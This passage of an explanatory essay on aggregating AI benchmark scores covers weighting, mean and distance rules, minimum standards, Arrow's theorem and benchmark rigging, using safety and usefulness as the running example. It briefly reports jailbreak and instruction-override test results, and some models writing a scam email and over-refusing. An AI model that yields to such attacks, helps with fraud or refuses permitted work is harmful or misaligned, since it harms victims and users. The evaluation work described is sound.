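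FinTrace shows why a metric with a narrow range of scores may deserve its small influence. Among its nine metrics, one rewards models for not repeating tool calls and another measures whether they picked the right tools. The 13 models scored between 0.906 and 1.000 on the first and between 0.109 and 0.896 on the second, so the second has about eight times the range at the same nominal weight. Qwen-3.5-9B got the only perfect score for avoiding repetition but came last overall. Cao and colleagues explain that weak models look efficient because they call very few tools, or the wrong ones. Min-max scaling would have made avoiding repetition count as much as choosing the right tools.

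The same imbalance appears in safety scores. aiXamine divides its tests into nine groups, which it calls services, and gives each a nominal weight of 1/9. Among its 20 highest-scoring models, scores on the jailbreak resistance service range from 47.4 to 99.5, while scores on the safety alignment service, which covers plain harmful requests, range from 85.2 to 99.3. Jailbreak resistance can therefore separate two of these models by at most 5.8 points in the total, and safety alignment by at most 1.6. First and twentieth place are 8.4 points apart.

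A score's effective weight also varies from model to model when the formula is non-linear. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that process images and text, combines seven scores with a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. Each score has a nominal weight of 1/7, or 0.14, but two of the seven had average effective weights of 0.29 and 0.26 across 42 models.

### One column that decided a ranking

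EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) shows how far the two kinds of weight can differ. The index grades models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions, all weighted equally. In the version online in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex scored 76.4, 100, 1.94 and 78 on these criteria, for an average of 64 and a grade of C.

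On the third component, eight of the 14 models scored between 0 and 2.24, and the other six scored between 47.29 and 97.2. Those six took the first six places, so a component with a quarter of the nominal weight decided which models ranked highest. On the average of the other three components, GPT-5-Codex scores 84.8 and would have come fourth instead of seventh. DeepSeek V3.2 averages 74.0 and would have come eleventh instead of fourth.

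Such a split might reflect a real difference in behaviour, or it might come from a fault in the test, such as a grader that misreads one style of answer. A fault is worth checking for because GPT-5.2 scored 79.1 while its sister model GPT-5-Codex scored 1.94. EuroSafeAI labelled the data preliminary. An effective weight this far above the nominal one is a good reason to read the underlying answers before publishing a rank.

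By June, EuroSafeAI's table listed 17 models with only three component scores each, none below 48. The totals matched the average of the three scores, although the description still referred to four dimensions. GPT-5-Codex was no longer listed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still first, but its total had fallen from 88 to 81. Dropping the erratic column alone would have lowered its April total only to 85.4, so at least some of the remaining results must also have changed. A reader who saw only the two totals could have concluded that the model had become less safe.

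### The case for equal weights

Most composite indicators use equal weights, according to the OECD handbook. The argument for equal weights has three premises, each supporting a somewhat different conclusion.

The first premise is that nobody has an agreed ranking of importance. This is true of language models, since hospitals, schools and software firms want different things and no expert body has the standing to decide between them. But equal weights aren't the only response. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, starts from the same premise and uses "benefit of the doubt" weights instead. This method solves a small optimisation problem for each organisation to find the weights that give it the highest score, on condition that no organisation would score above 1 with those weights. The method is fair in the sense that no candidate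 can blame its result on the weights. Applied to the two pillar averages of the example, it gives all four models a score of 1, because each of them leads under some choice of weights, so the evaluator avoids a value judgment but can no longer rank the models.

The second premise is transparency. Anyone can check an average by hand, and an evaluator who has committed to equal weights can't adjust them until a favourite wins. The Token Efficiency Index also calculates an equal-weight score as a baseline for this reason. A more sophisticated method is hard to justify if it ranks the candidates almost identically. However, unequal weights are also transparent if they are published, and they can also be simple and fixed in advance. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run a simulated shop, weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1, and a reader can check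 the total score just as easily.

The third premise is that equal weights work surprisingly well. Robyn Dawes's 1979 psychology paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a handful of measurements. In one case, the University of Oregon admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's ratings of them years later. A regression, which derives the best weights from past data, reached 0.38 when tested on students it had not seen. Adding up standardised test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college with equal weights reached 0.48.

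Equal weights beat the human judges in all five studies that Dawes reviewed. They also beat regression in three of the four studies with a comparable figure. The exception was a study of 861 psychiatric patients and 11 measurements, in which regression reached 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. This fits his explanation that regression weights are unstable when data are scarce. He estimated that they need 15 or 20 observations per measurement before they outperform equal weights on new cases. Dawes also argued that roughly correct weights are enough, because predictions change little when the weights differ somewhat from the best ones.

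An evaluator with four models and four components has far too little data for regression, so the argument seems to apply, provided the measurements meet the conditions Dawes stated. They must be on a standard scale, because he considered equal weighting of unlike raw units "nonsensical". The direction of each measurement must be known, as it is in the example. The measurements must also not be negatively correlated with each other.

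For safety and usefulness, the argument fails at the last condition. If two standardised measurements X and Y have correlation r, the composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r). When X and Y are unrelated, this is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives, so doubling the weight on either makes a modest difference. Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests, which lowers the correlation between the composites to 0.60. In the invented example, the two pillars correlate at −0.98 and the composites at about −0.8, so doubling the weight on one pillar produces nearly the opposite ranking from doubling it on the other.

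| Model | Safety counts double | Rank | Usefulness counts double | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.0 | 2 | 81.0 | 3 |
| B | 84.0 | 3 | 83.0 | 2 |
| C | 87.2 | 1 | 77.8 | 4 |
| D | 74.0 | 4 | 84.0 | 1 |

A combined score for safety and usefulness also doesn't predict any later result that could prove one set of weights right. Dawes could show that equal weights work because he could compare the forecasts with faculty ratings that came in later. He extended the argument to outcomes that nobody can yet measure, such as a student's eventual success in the profession, but he still assumed that an outcome exists.

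One of his cases does resemble the evaluator's problem. In the 1970s Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and critics objected that it would cause worse injuries. Researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should do and drew three dimensions from their answers: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones, and everyone accepted the bullet that scored highest.

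Equal weights were a successful compromise there. It helped that the chosen bullet was better than the police's existing one on all three dimensions, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. Dawes adds that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every dimension. A different compromise might have selected another of those eight. All four models in the example are on the frontier, so which one scores highest depends on the choice of weights.

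### Equal by what grouping

Even an evaluator who accepts the three premises should hesitate to go from "we don't know which matters more" to "they matter equally". Not knowing whether a parcel weighs one kilogram or nine is no reason to conclude that it weighs five. The OECD handbook says that equal weighting does not mean "no weights", and that it can disguise the lack of any basis for the numbers.

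Equal weighting is a problem in practice because its effect depends on how the evaluator divides the subject into tests. As shown earlier, duplicating the test of harmful requests lifted C above B. Adding a third safety test that exactly repeats each model's safety average does the same. Safety's share of the total rises from 1/2 to 3/5, even though each test still has the same weight as the others, and the averages become 85.8 for A, 85.3 for C, 83.8 for B and 76.0 for D.

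The usual response is to weight the pillars equally, which keeps safety's share at half however many redundant tests it contains. This is the better default, but the result still depends on how the evaluator groups tests into pillars. One evaluator might separate answering sensitive requests from completing tasks and give each of the three resulting pillars one third. D would then lead with 84.0. Another might separate resistance to injected instructions, as a matter of security, from the handling of harmful requests. C would then lead with 87.2. Both evaluators would be using equal weights, but splitting a pillar in two doubles its weight relative to the other, so these totals match those in the table above.

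A more mechanical remedy is to give a benchmark less weight when others resemble it. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) gives each pair of benchmarks a similarity between 0 and 1, based on their descriptions. It then adds up each benchmark's similarities, including 1 for itself, and weights the benchmark by the inverse of that sum. Two identical benchmarks that have similarity 0 to all others each have a sum of 2 and a weight of 1/2, so together they count as one. If two benchmarks have similarity k to each other and 0 to all others, including the second raises the total weight by (1 − k) / (1 + k), which is 1 for an unrelated benchmark, 1/3 for a half-similar one and 0 for a copy.

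This protects against padding, and the evaluator no longer has to draw firm lines between groups. But someone still has to decide how quickly similarity should fall with distance, and descriptions can mislead, since two tests may sound alike and catch different failures. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003, but it was still debatable whether they measured one thing or two. A correlation or similarity score can't settle that without an analysis of what each indicator is for.

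### Weights from experts and weights from data

If equal weights are a choice, an evaluator might prefer to choose weights openly by asking experts in the field. One way to do this is budget allocation, in which each expert divides a fixed number of points, say 100, among the components. According to the OECD handbook, this works for at most 10 to 12 components, because dividing points among more overtaxes the experts.

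The question experts are asked matters more than the procedure. They usually answer by rating how important each component is, but the weights in a weighted average set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. An expert who gives safety 70 points and usefulness 30 may mean only that safety matters a great deal. With those weights, however, one point of safety is worth 70/30 = 2.3 points of usefulness. In the example, handling four more of the 400 harmful requests safely would make up for leaving about six more of the 250 sensitive requests unanswered. Experts who are shown this trade-off can accept or reject it, and will often want to revise their weights.

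Weights can also come from the data. Statistical methods can give more weight to components that carry more of the shared variation, or more information that the others lack. These weights don't require a panel of experts, but they change whenever the data change. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which scores benchmarks instead of models, reports that its three weights moved by at most 1.8 percentage points after an update added 16 models and 27 benchmarks. That change is small, but a score based on four models would not be as stable.

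The best-known fitted composite for language models is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its method, borrowed from educational testing, assumes that each model has a single level of capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The method then finds the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. This fit determines each benchmark's influence, so nobody sets it by hand. Scores on the index can exceed 100, with GPT-5 at 150.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29. Few models have taken every benchmark, but unlike an average, the fit can handle the missing scores because it needs only some overlap between the benchmarks that different models have taken.

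The method suits capability because capability benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. It would work badly in the four-model example, where the strongest pattern is that models good at safety are poor at usefulness. A single fitted factor would give the two pillars opposite signs, so the score would measure caution, with C at one end and D at the other, and a high score would be no more desirable than a low one. Fitted weights describe how the components move together and don't measure how much a mishandled request matters to the people it affects.

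### Replacing one weight by a range

An evaluator who can't defend a single weight can report which model leads at each weight. With two pillars, let w be the weight on safety, so the total is w × safety + (1 − w) × usefulness. Model A's total is 93w + 75(1 − w) = 75 + 18w, B's is 82 + 3w, C's is 68.5 + 28w and D's is 94 − 30w. A overtakes B where 75 + 18w = 82 + 3w, which gives w = 7/15, or about 0.467. The same method gives the other crossings.

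| Weight on safety (w) | Leading model | One safety point is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.364 | D | less than 0.57 usefulness points |
| 0.364 to 0.467 | B | 0.57 to 0.88 |
| 0.467 to 0.65 | A | 0.88 to 1.86 |
| Above 0.65 | C | more than 1.86 |

The equal weight of 0.5 lies close to the lower edge of A's range, which also shows how small A's half-point lead over B is. Model D is even more sensitive to the weight. It comes first when w is below 0.364 and last when w is above 0.440, so any firm placement of D relies heavily on the second decimal place of w.

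The last column may be the most useful part of the table. A hospital can use it to decide whether a point of safety is worth more or less than 1.86 points of usefulness, without settling on an exact weight such as 0.6 or 0.7, and it can ignore the boundaries that don't affect its decision. D leads over 36% of the scale, but that doesn't make it 36% likely to be the right choice, because there may be hardly any buyers whose weights fall in that range.

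The boundaries also depend on how the evaluator normalised the components. With min-max scaling, D leads at weights below 0.434, C leads at weights above it, and A and B never lead. Evaluators who publish a range should therefore state the scale they used.

With more than two components, the possible weightings no longer fit on a single line, so evaluators usually try thousands of random sets of weights and count how often the models' order changes. The results vary considerably between benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) tried 10,000 random weightings of six capability benchmarks; the leading model changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the random weights stayed close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of trials.

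In other benchmarks, the weights hardly matter. StoreBench compared its usual weights with a version that raised the weight on reliability from 0.2 to 0.4 and another that counted only business results. Among its seven models, the only change was in fifth and sixth place, where Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.014 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, swapped. *CogArena* (2026), which puts models through behavioural experiments from psychology, averaged over all sessions and found the same order under four weightings, one of which ignored two of the three components. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models adapt their tone to instructions, the same four models led under every composite rule, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. Reweighting changes little when the leading models are good at everything. It has the most effect when models have different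 strengths, as they usually do when safety and usefulness conflict.

### Six profiles for fifteen models

The most detailed evidence on safety scores comes from aiXamine. Deniz and colleagues tested 121 models on nine services, including hallucination, code security, privacy, over-refusal and resistance to jailbreaks. They then defined six stakeholder profiles, each with its own weights for the nine services. One profile weights the services equally, and the others represent healthcare, a code assistant, a customer chatbot, a content moderator and research. The healthcare profile emphasises hallucination, privacy and safety. The researchers took the 15 models that scored highest under equal weights and ranked them again under each profile.

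Four models ranked first, depending on the profile. GPT-5 led under the uniform, code assistant and content moderator profiles, Claude-4.5 under healthcare, Gemini 3 under customer chatbot and GPT-4o under research. On average, a model's best and worst ranks were 6.2 places apart, and 8 of the 15 models moved by more than five places. GPT-4o moved most, from 1st under research to 14th under code assistant, because it had the highest privacy score of the group, 91.1, and one of the lowest scores for resisting jailbreaks, 51.4. GPT-5 and Grok 4 never moved by more than two places.

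The researchers compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Tau averaged 0.455 between the profiles, so on average about 27% of pairs changed order when the profile changed.

The researchers devised the profiles themselves, as they acknowledge. A careful choice of emphases could make the rankings look more or less stable, so they also drew 10,000 random sets of weights. Tau between the uniform ranking and the random ones averaged 0.775, which suggests much more stability. But that figure covers all the evaluated models, including weak ones that stay near the bottom under almost any weights, while the 0.455 covers only the 15 strongest, whose uniform scores lie within 7 points of each other. The second figure is more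 relevant to a buyer choosing between the leading products. Even in the random trials, eight models came first at least once, although one of the four with the highest uniform scores came first in 82% of them.

The researchers last tested the proprietary models in November and December 2025. Several of their labels in these rankings refer to smaller models in a family. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Their ranks under any of the six profiles can't be applied to the larger models in the same families.

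## Averages, penalties and minimum standards

Compensation means letting a high result on one component make up for a low result on another. The weights set how large a gain on one component is needed to offset a given loss on another. The formula determines whether that ratio stays fixed and whether the evaluator allows compensation at all.

A plain average lets gains on one component offset equal losses on another, however large. In the example, one point on the harmful-requests component represents 4 of the 400 requests, and one point on task completion represents 5 of the 500 tasks. A model can therefore mishandle four more harmful requests, complete five more tasks and keep the same total. If the tasks are coding problems and one of the four requests asks for help with a weapon, better coding offsets helping with the weapon in the total.

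### When compensation is acceptable

Compensation is easiest to defend when the people who bear the loss also get the gain and can repair the loss. A software firm might choose a model that writes better code and worse documentation, because its staff benefit from the code and can correct the documentation. Neither condition holds for the weapon, because its victims get nothing from the better code and nobody can undo the harm.

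Ruling out all tradeoffs doesn't work either. If no amount of usefulness could make up for a mishandled harmful request, the evaluator would end up recommending a model that refuses everything. Many harmful requests are also far less serious than a request for a weapon, and a buyer could reasonably accept a few more spam emails in return for a model that gets more work done. The evaluator should therefore separate severe harms from mild ones before choosing a formula. If a single component counts spam and weapons equally, good results on spam can offset bad results on weapons, whatever formula the evaluator applies afterwards.

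A good score on one safety test can also offset a poor score on another. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, scored 24 models by their mean on five safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, which tests harmful requests, Mixtral Instruct (8x7B) scored 0.451 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.981. That gap of 0.53 lowers Mixtral's mean by only 0.106 relative to Claude's, and a model could in principle make up the difference by doing well on questions about social bias. The researchers state that their benchmark can't designate a model as safe, because it doesn't cover all risks. Averaging is a second reason for caution, because a model can have a good mean despite a very poor result on one of the five benchmarks.

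### Four formulas

The table gives four common rules for combining n components, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows roughly how much the score falls when a component with value x loses one point.

| Rule | Formula | Cost of one lost point |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 1/n on every component |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | score / (n × x) |
| Minimum | the lowest of x₁, …, xₙ | 1 on the lowest component, 0 on the others |
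| Distance to the ideal point | 100 − √[((100 − x₁)² + … + (100 − xₙ)²) / n] | (100 − x) / (n × (100 − score)) |

The ideal point is a score of 100 on everything. With two pillars, the last formula takes the straight-line distance from (100, 100), divides it by the square root of 2, and subtracts the result from 100. The division ensures that a model with 0 on both pillars scores 0.

Model A (93 for safety, 75 for usefulness) and model D (64 and 94) show how the effect of losing one point differs. The next table applies each rule to the two pillars and gives the exact effect.

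| Rule | A loses a safety point | A loses a usefulness point | D loses a safety point | D loses a usefulness point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to the ideal point | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

Under the arithmetic mean, losing a point lowers the score by the same amount on either pillar. The geometric mean penalises losses on the weaker pillar somewhat more, and the distance rule penalises them much more. The minimum doesn't let a strong pillar compensate for a weak one, but it discards most of the evidence. For example, A could lose 18 points of safety before its minimum changed.

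The rules give two different leaders among the four models. In this table, the first three rules use the four components, and the distance rule uses the two pillars.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Distance to the ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0 | 83.4 | 70 | 81.6 |
| B | 83.5 | 83.4 | 78 | 83.4 |
| C | 82.5 | 80.1 | 52 | 77.6 |
| D | 79.0 | 77.5 | 60 | 74.2 |

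Rules that penalise unevenness favour model B. It leads by 8 points on the minimum and by 1.8 on the distance rule. On the geometric mean, B is ahead of A by less than 0.01. If the evaluator takes the geometric mean of the two pillars instead, A is ahead by 0.03, so the order of the two models on the geometric mean is not meaningful.

The apology program, whose arithmetic mean is 50, scores 29.3 on the distance rule and 0 on the geometric mean and the minimum. The geometric mean gives 0 to any model that fails one test completely. That may seem right for a useless program, but the cause could also be a fault in the test, so an evaluator who uses the geometric mean should check every very low result by hand.

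Replacing an arithmetic mean with a geometric mean is also a poor way to penalize rare, severe failures more heavily. Suppose model C's score on harmful requests drops from 99 to 98, so that it mishandles eight requests instead of four. Its failures have doubled, but its geometric mean falls by only 0.20, less than the 0.25 its arithmetic mean would lose. This is because the geometric mean depends on proportional changes in successes, and going from 99 to 98 is a change of about 1%.

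### Libra-Leaderboard's distance rule

The distance rule comes from *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a leaderboard designed for this problem. It combined a safety score and a capability score, both between 0 and 1, for each of 26 models from 14 organisations. The paper appeared at a conference in April 2025.

The researchers compared three formulas for combining safety and capability scores. They rejected the simple average because it rewards a developer who raises one score and ignores the other as much as one who improves both. The root mean square squares the two scores, averages the squares and takes the square root. It favours imbalance, though the researchers say only that it doesn't actively promote balance. A model with scores of 100 and 0 gets 70.7, while a model with 50 and 50 gets 50. In the example, it gives A 84.5, C 83.7, B 83.5 and D 80.4, which puts C ahead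 of the more even B. The researchers chose the third formula, the distance to the ideal point, because they think overall quality should reflect how well a developer improves safety and capability together.

The first release tested safety with 57 datasets of four types: openly risky prompts, adversarial attacks, attempts to override a model's instructions, and harmless prompts that a model might refuse, so over-refusal counted under safety. Among the 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked first, although it did badly on a test of attempts to extract a hidden prompt. Commercial models generally did better than open ones, and models tended to handle openly risky prompts better than adversarial attacks. Average scores on the safety tasks ranged from 0.31 to 0.99, and about a third of the tasks were close to saturation, with averages above 0.9.

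The distance rule applies only between the two scores. The paper averages each model's safety results across tasks, so a strong result on one kind of attack can still make up for a weak result on another.

Squaring the shortfalls is also a choice. The exponent controls how much the evaluator lets a strong score compensate for a weak one. With an exponent of 1, the formula becomes the plain average, and as the exponent grows, it approaches the minimum. In the example, B overtakes A once the exponent passes about 1.2. Li and colleagues explain why they wanted a rule that rewards balance, but their argument is not a reason to choose 2 over 1.5 or 3.

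The rule reduces two scores to one ranking, however carefully the evaluator picks the exponent. A model with 95 for safety and 70 for usefulness gets the same combined score, 78.5, as a model with 70 for safety and 95 for usefulness, although a hospital or a games studio would be unlikely to consider the two interchangeable.

Rewarding balance can also let a small gain in usefulness offset a large loss of safety when a model is already safe. If model C answered five more of the 250 sensitive requests, its usefulness would rise by one point, and under the distance rule it could then mishandle about 40 more of the 400 harmful requests without lowering its total. Under the plain average it could mishandle only eight more. An evaluator who wants to guarantee a level of safety therefore cannot rely on the distance rule to do so.

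### Floors

A floor is a minimum standard for one component. A model that falls below it gets no rank, however well it does on the other components. The evaluator can still average the scores of models that meet the floor, so a strong result on one component can offset a weak result on another, unless the weak result is low enough to be dangerous.

A floor of 65 on every component excludes C, which answers only 52% of the sensitive requests, and D, which resists only 60% of the injected instructions. The plain average then ranks A above B. Any floor above 60 and up to 70 gives the same result. A floor of 60 would keep D, and a floor of 71 would also exclude A.

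Applying the same minimum standards to every use is hard to justify, though. Model C fails only because it refuses too much, which may rule it out for a clinic but not for a children's homework site. An evaluator who publishes for many kinds of buyer might set minimums only for the safety components and let each buyer decide how useful a model must be.

A firm should set the floor according to the consequences of failure. Suppose it expects 200 injected instructions a year to reach its assistant, each successful one costs $5,000 to fix, and the firm can bear losses of $350,000. It can then tolerate 70 successful attacks out of 200, so the floor is 65% resisted. If each success cost $50,000, the firm could tolerate only seven, the floor would be 96.5%, and none of the four models would pass. The firm would have to either keep the assistant away from outside documents or add a filter and test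 the product again.

This calculation assumes that the test resembles the attacks the firm will face, which is doubtful because attackers adapt. Kaiyom and colleagues compared nine models on ordinary HarmBench prompts and on prompts with automatically generated attacks added. Scores were on average 25.9% lower with the attacks. A floor based on the ordinary prompts would admit models that fail against a determined attacker, so the evaluator should use the prompts with attacks or leave a wide margin.

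A minimum standard can also be justified in two common-sense ways. It can be set at the performance of whatever the buyer uses now, since a replacement shouldn't be less safe without a good reason. Or it can be a test so basic that any failure needs an explanation, which remains useful even when most models score near the maximum. Kaiyom and colleagues use the 100 blunt requests of SimpleSafetyTests as a rough lower bound of this kind, yet Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote an email persuading strangers to send money. One such failure lowers a mean of five benchmarks by at most 0.002. If the test were a minimum standard, the evaluator would at least have to look at the answer.

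Whatever the justification, the evaluator should set the floor before seeing the results. Someone who already knows that D scored 60 and A scored 70 can set the floor to decide which model wins.

Floors are hard to apply to scores near them, because every result has a margin of error. D's 60% on the injected instructions has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%, and A's 70% on the sensitive requests has one of about 64% to 76%. Both intervals include the floor of 65%, so the tests don't establish that D is below it or that A is above it. There are three ways to treat such cases, and each leaves a different group of models.

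- Only models whose whole interval lies above the floor pass. B is then the only one left.
- Only models whose whole interval lies below the floor fail. C is then the only one excluded.
- The first rule applies to safety and the second to usefulness. A and B then pass.

The third option is usually the most sensible, because wrongly admitting an unsafe model tends to do more damage than wrongly admitting an unhelpful one, whose unhelpfulness a buyer will soon notice. The evaluator can also run more tests. If D kept resisting 60% of the injected instructions, testing it on about 370 in total instead of 200 would bring its whole interval below 65%. Until then, "not yet determined" is more accurate than "pass" or "fail". Another option is to set two floors and allow a model that scores between them to be used with extra safeguards.

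### Dominance

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Checking this requires no formula or weights. For example, B, with 85 for safety and 82 for usefulness, would dominate a fifth model with 84 and 80. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the distance rule would all put B ahead of that model, whatever positive weights the evaluator chose.

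None of the four models beats another on both safety and usefulness, because their order on safety (C, A, B, D) is the reverse of their order on usefulness. Their overall order therefore depends entirely on the rule and the weights.

An evaluator can still remove dominated models and publish the rest as the Pareto frontier. This is a modest result, and it gets weaker as components are added, because a model that is best on any one component stays on the frontier. The frontier can also include models that no choice of weights would rank first. Suppose a fifth model scored 88 for safety and 76 for usefulness. No other model would dominate it, but A or B would have a higher weighted average at every weight. A model like this may still be a good choice for some users.

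The word "frontier" can mislead when it marks the models to worry about instead of the best ones. Concordia AI, which monitors risks in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control, publishes a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on it if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score, so the frontier picks out capable models with low safety scores. If usefulness stands in for capability in the example, all four models are on the ordinary frontier, but only D is on the risk frontier, because it is more useful and less safe than each of the others.

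Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. A monitor who averaged the two into one safety score would have reported moderate progress.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

Evaluators can count wins instead of putting components on a common scale. A model's win rate on a component is the share of other models it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all components. HELM, Stanford's framework for testing language models, originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests used different metrics, and averaging the raw scores would have mixed unlike units.

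In the example, C has a mean win rate of 0.67, A and D have 0.50 each, and B has 0.33. B, which leads under the distance rule, comes last here because it is seldom first on any measure. Win rates also ignore the size of a win. A's 2-point lead over B on task completion counts as much as B's 16-point lead over A on the sensitive requests.

*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) replaced the mean win rate with the mean score because the win rate depends on which models are in the comparison, and because small differences in a score can reverse ranks. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a later leaderboard from the same group, also reports mean scores.

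The first problem shows up in the example when the evaluator compares A and D, alone and then with a third model.

| Models compared | A's mean win rate | D's mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, D and B | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| A, D and C | 0.38 | 0.50 |

A and D are tied when compared alone. Adding B puts A ahead, and adding C instead puts D ahead, even though A's and D's own results haven't changed. On any test where a third model's result falls between theirs, the better of the two gets an extra win. B's results fall between theirs on both safety tests, which gives A two extra wins, and on the sensitive requests, which gives D one. C's result falls between theirs only on task completion, which gives D one extra win.

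The change to mean scores made the size of each lead count again, so a high score on one benchmark could make up for lower scores on others. Among the 22 models that Xu and colleagues tested on five benchmarks, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, mainly because of a high score in olympiad-level mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674, although it had the best result on two of the five benchmarks.

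### Arrow's theorem

The problem with win rates is one case of a general result. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates and at least two voters, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet three modest conditions. For benchmarks, the models are the candidates and the metrics are the voters. The conditions are as follows.

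1. No single metric always dictates the result.
2. If every metric puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
3. The order of two models depends only on how the metrics order those two, and not on any third model.

The mean win rate violates the third condition. Majority voting between pairs of models satisfies it but can produce a circle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found one in HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and answer length. Each model wins one comparison and loses the other by two metrics to one, so there is no best model. The researchers searched over sets of three metrics and found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

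They also looked for reversals in average ranks, which give the same order as the mean win rate. On world history, they added Llama-2 to 15 other models. It was less accurate than all of them and slower than GPT-3.5, so nobody would choose it, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth and GPT-3.5 from fifth to fourth, which reversed their order. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

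Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. The arithmetic mean also uses the size of the differences between scores, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With fixed anchors, a third model can't change the order of the other two. But averaging requires the evaluator to assume that points on different components are comparable, which is the assumption that ranking was supposed to avoid.

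### What *Beyond Arrow* restores

The theorem requires the method to handle every possible set of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* drops that requirement and examines which patterns in the rankings make majority voting consistent while it still meets the three conditions. It covers three patterns.

- Single-peaked: the models can stand in one line, such as from small to large, so that each metric has a favourite point on the line and likes models less the further they are from it.
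- Group-separable: every set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric puts one group entirely above the other. Different metrics may prefer different groups.
- Distance-restricted: any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

Single-peakedness and group separability guarantee a consistent ranking only if the number of metrics is odd and at least three. The third pattern also needs at least three metrics, but the number can be even.

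The researchers checked 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, or 3,486 combinations. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. Majority voting was consistent more often, in 93.65% of individual cases, because the patterns are sufficient but not necessary for consistency. The figure for random rankings was 66.64%.

The rankings were single-peaked throughout in 99% of the combinations when all the metrics measured accuracy, but in only 33.1% when at least one measured speed or length. That limits what an evaluator of safety and usefulness can take from the paper. Consistent rankings are easiest to get when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, and then the choice of rule hardly matters. The paper's main tests include no safety metric, but safety and usefulness probably behave more like accuracy and speed than like two measures of accuracy.

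The four-model example shows that problems can still arise when the number of voters, here pillars or components, is even. The two pillars' rankings are single-peaked along the line C, A, B, D, but they put every pair of models in opposite orders, so every pair ties 1–1. The four components' rankings are group-separable, but they also produce ties. C beats A and B by three components to one, A beats B by the same margin, and D ties with all three. D is therefore level with both A and B, even though A beats B.

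When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other one. If there isn't one, the evaluator reports a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and chooses from it based on the needs of the application. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Forty gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. In the four-model example, D's ties prevent any smaller group from beating the rest, so the shortlist contains all four models and doesn't help a buyer choose.

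### How easily a developer can rig each rule

The scoring rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) study a developer who trains a model on some of the test sets to move it to the top of the ranking. They treat each test set as a voter and training on it as a bribe, which lets them use known results about rigged elections.

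They prove that under the mean win rate, finding the cheapest test sets to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers limited protection because the result concerns the worst case, and the researchers could compute exact answers for real leaderboards with standard software.

Those answers are more informative than the proof. For each model, they calculated the fewest test sets it would have to train on to come first. The table gives the median over all models for MMLU and for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 reasoning tasks.

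| Rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

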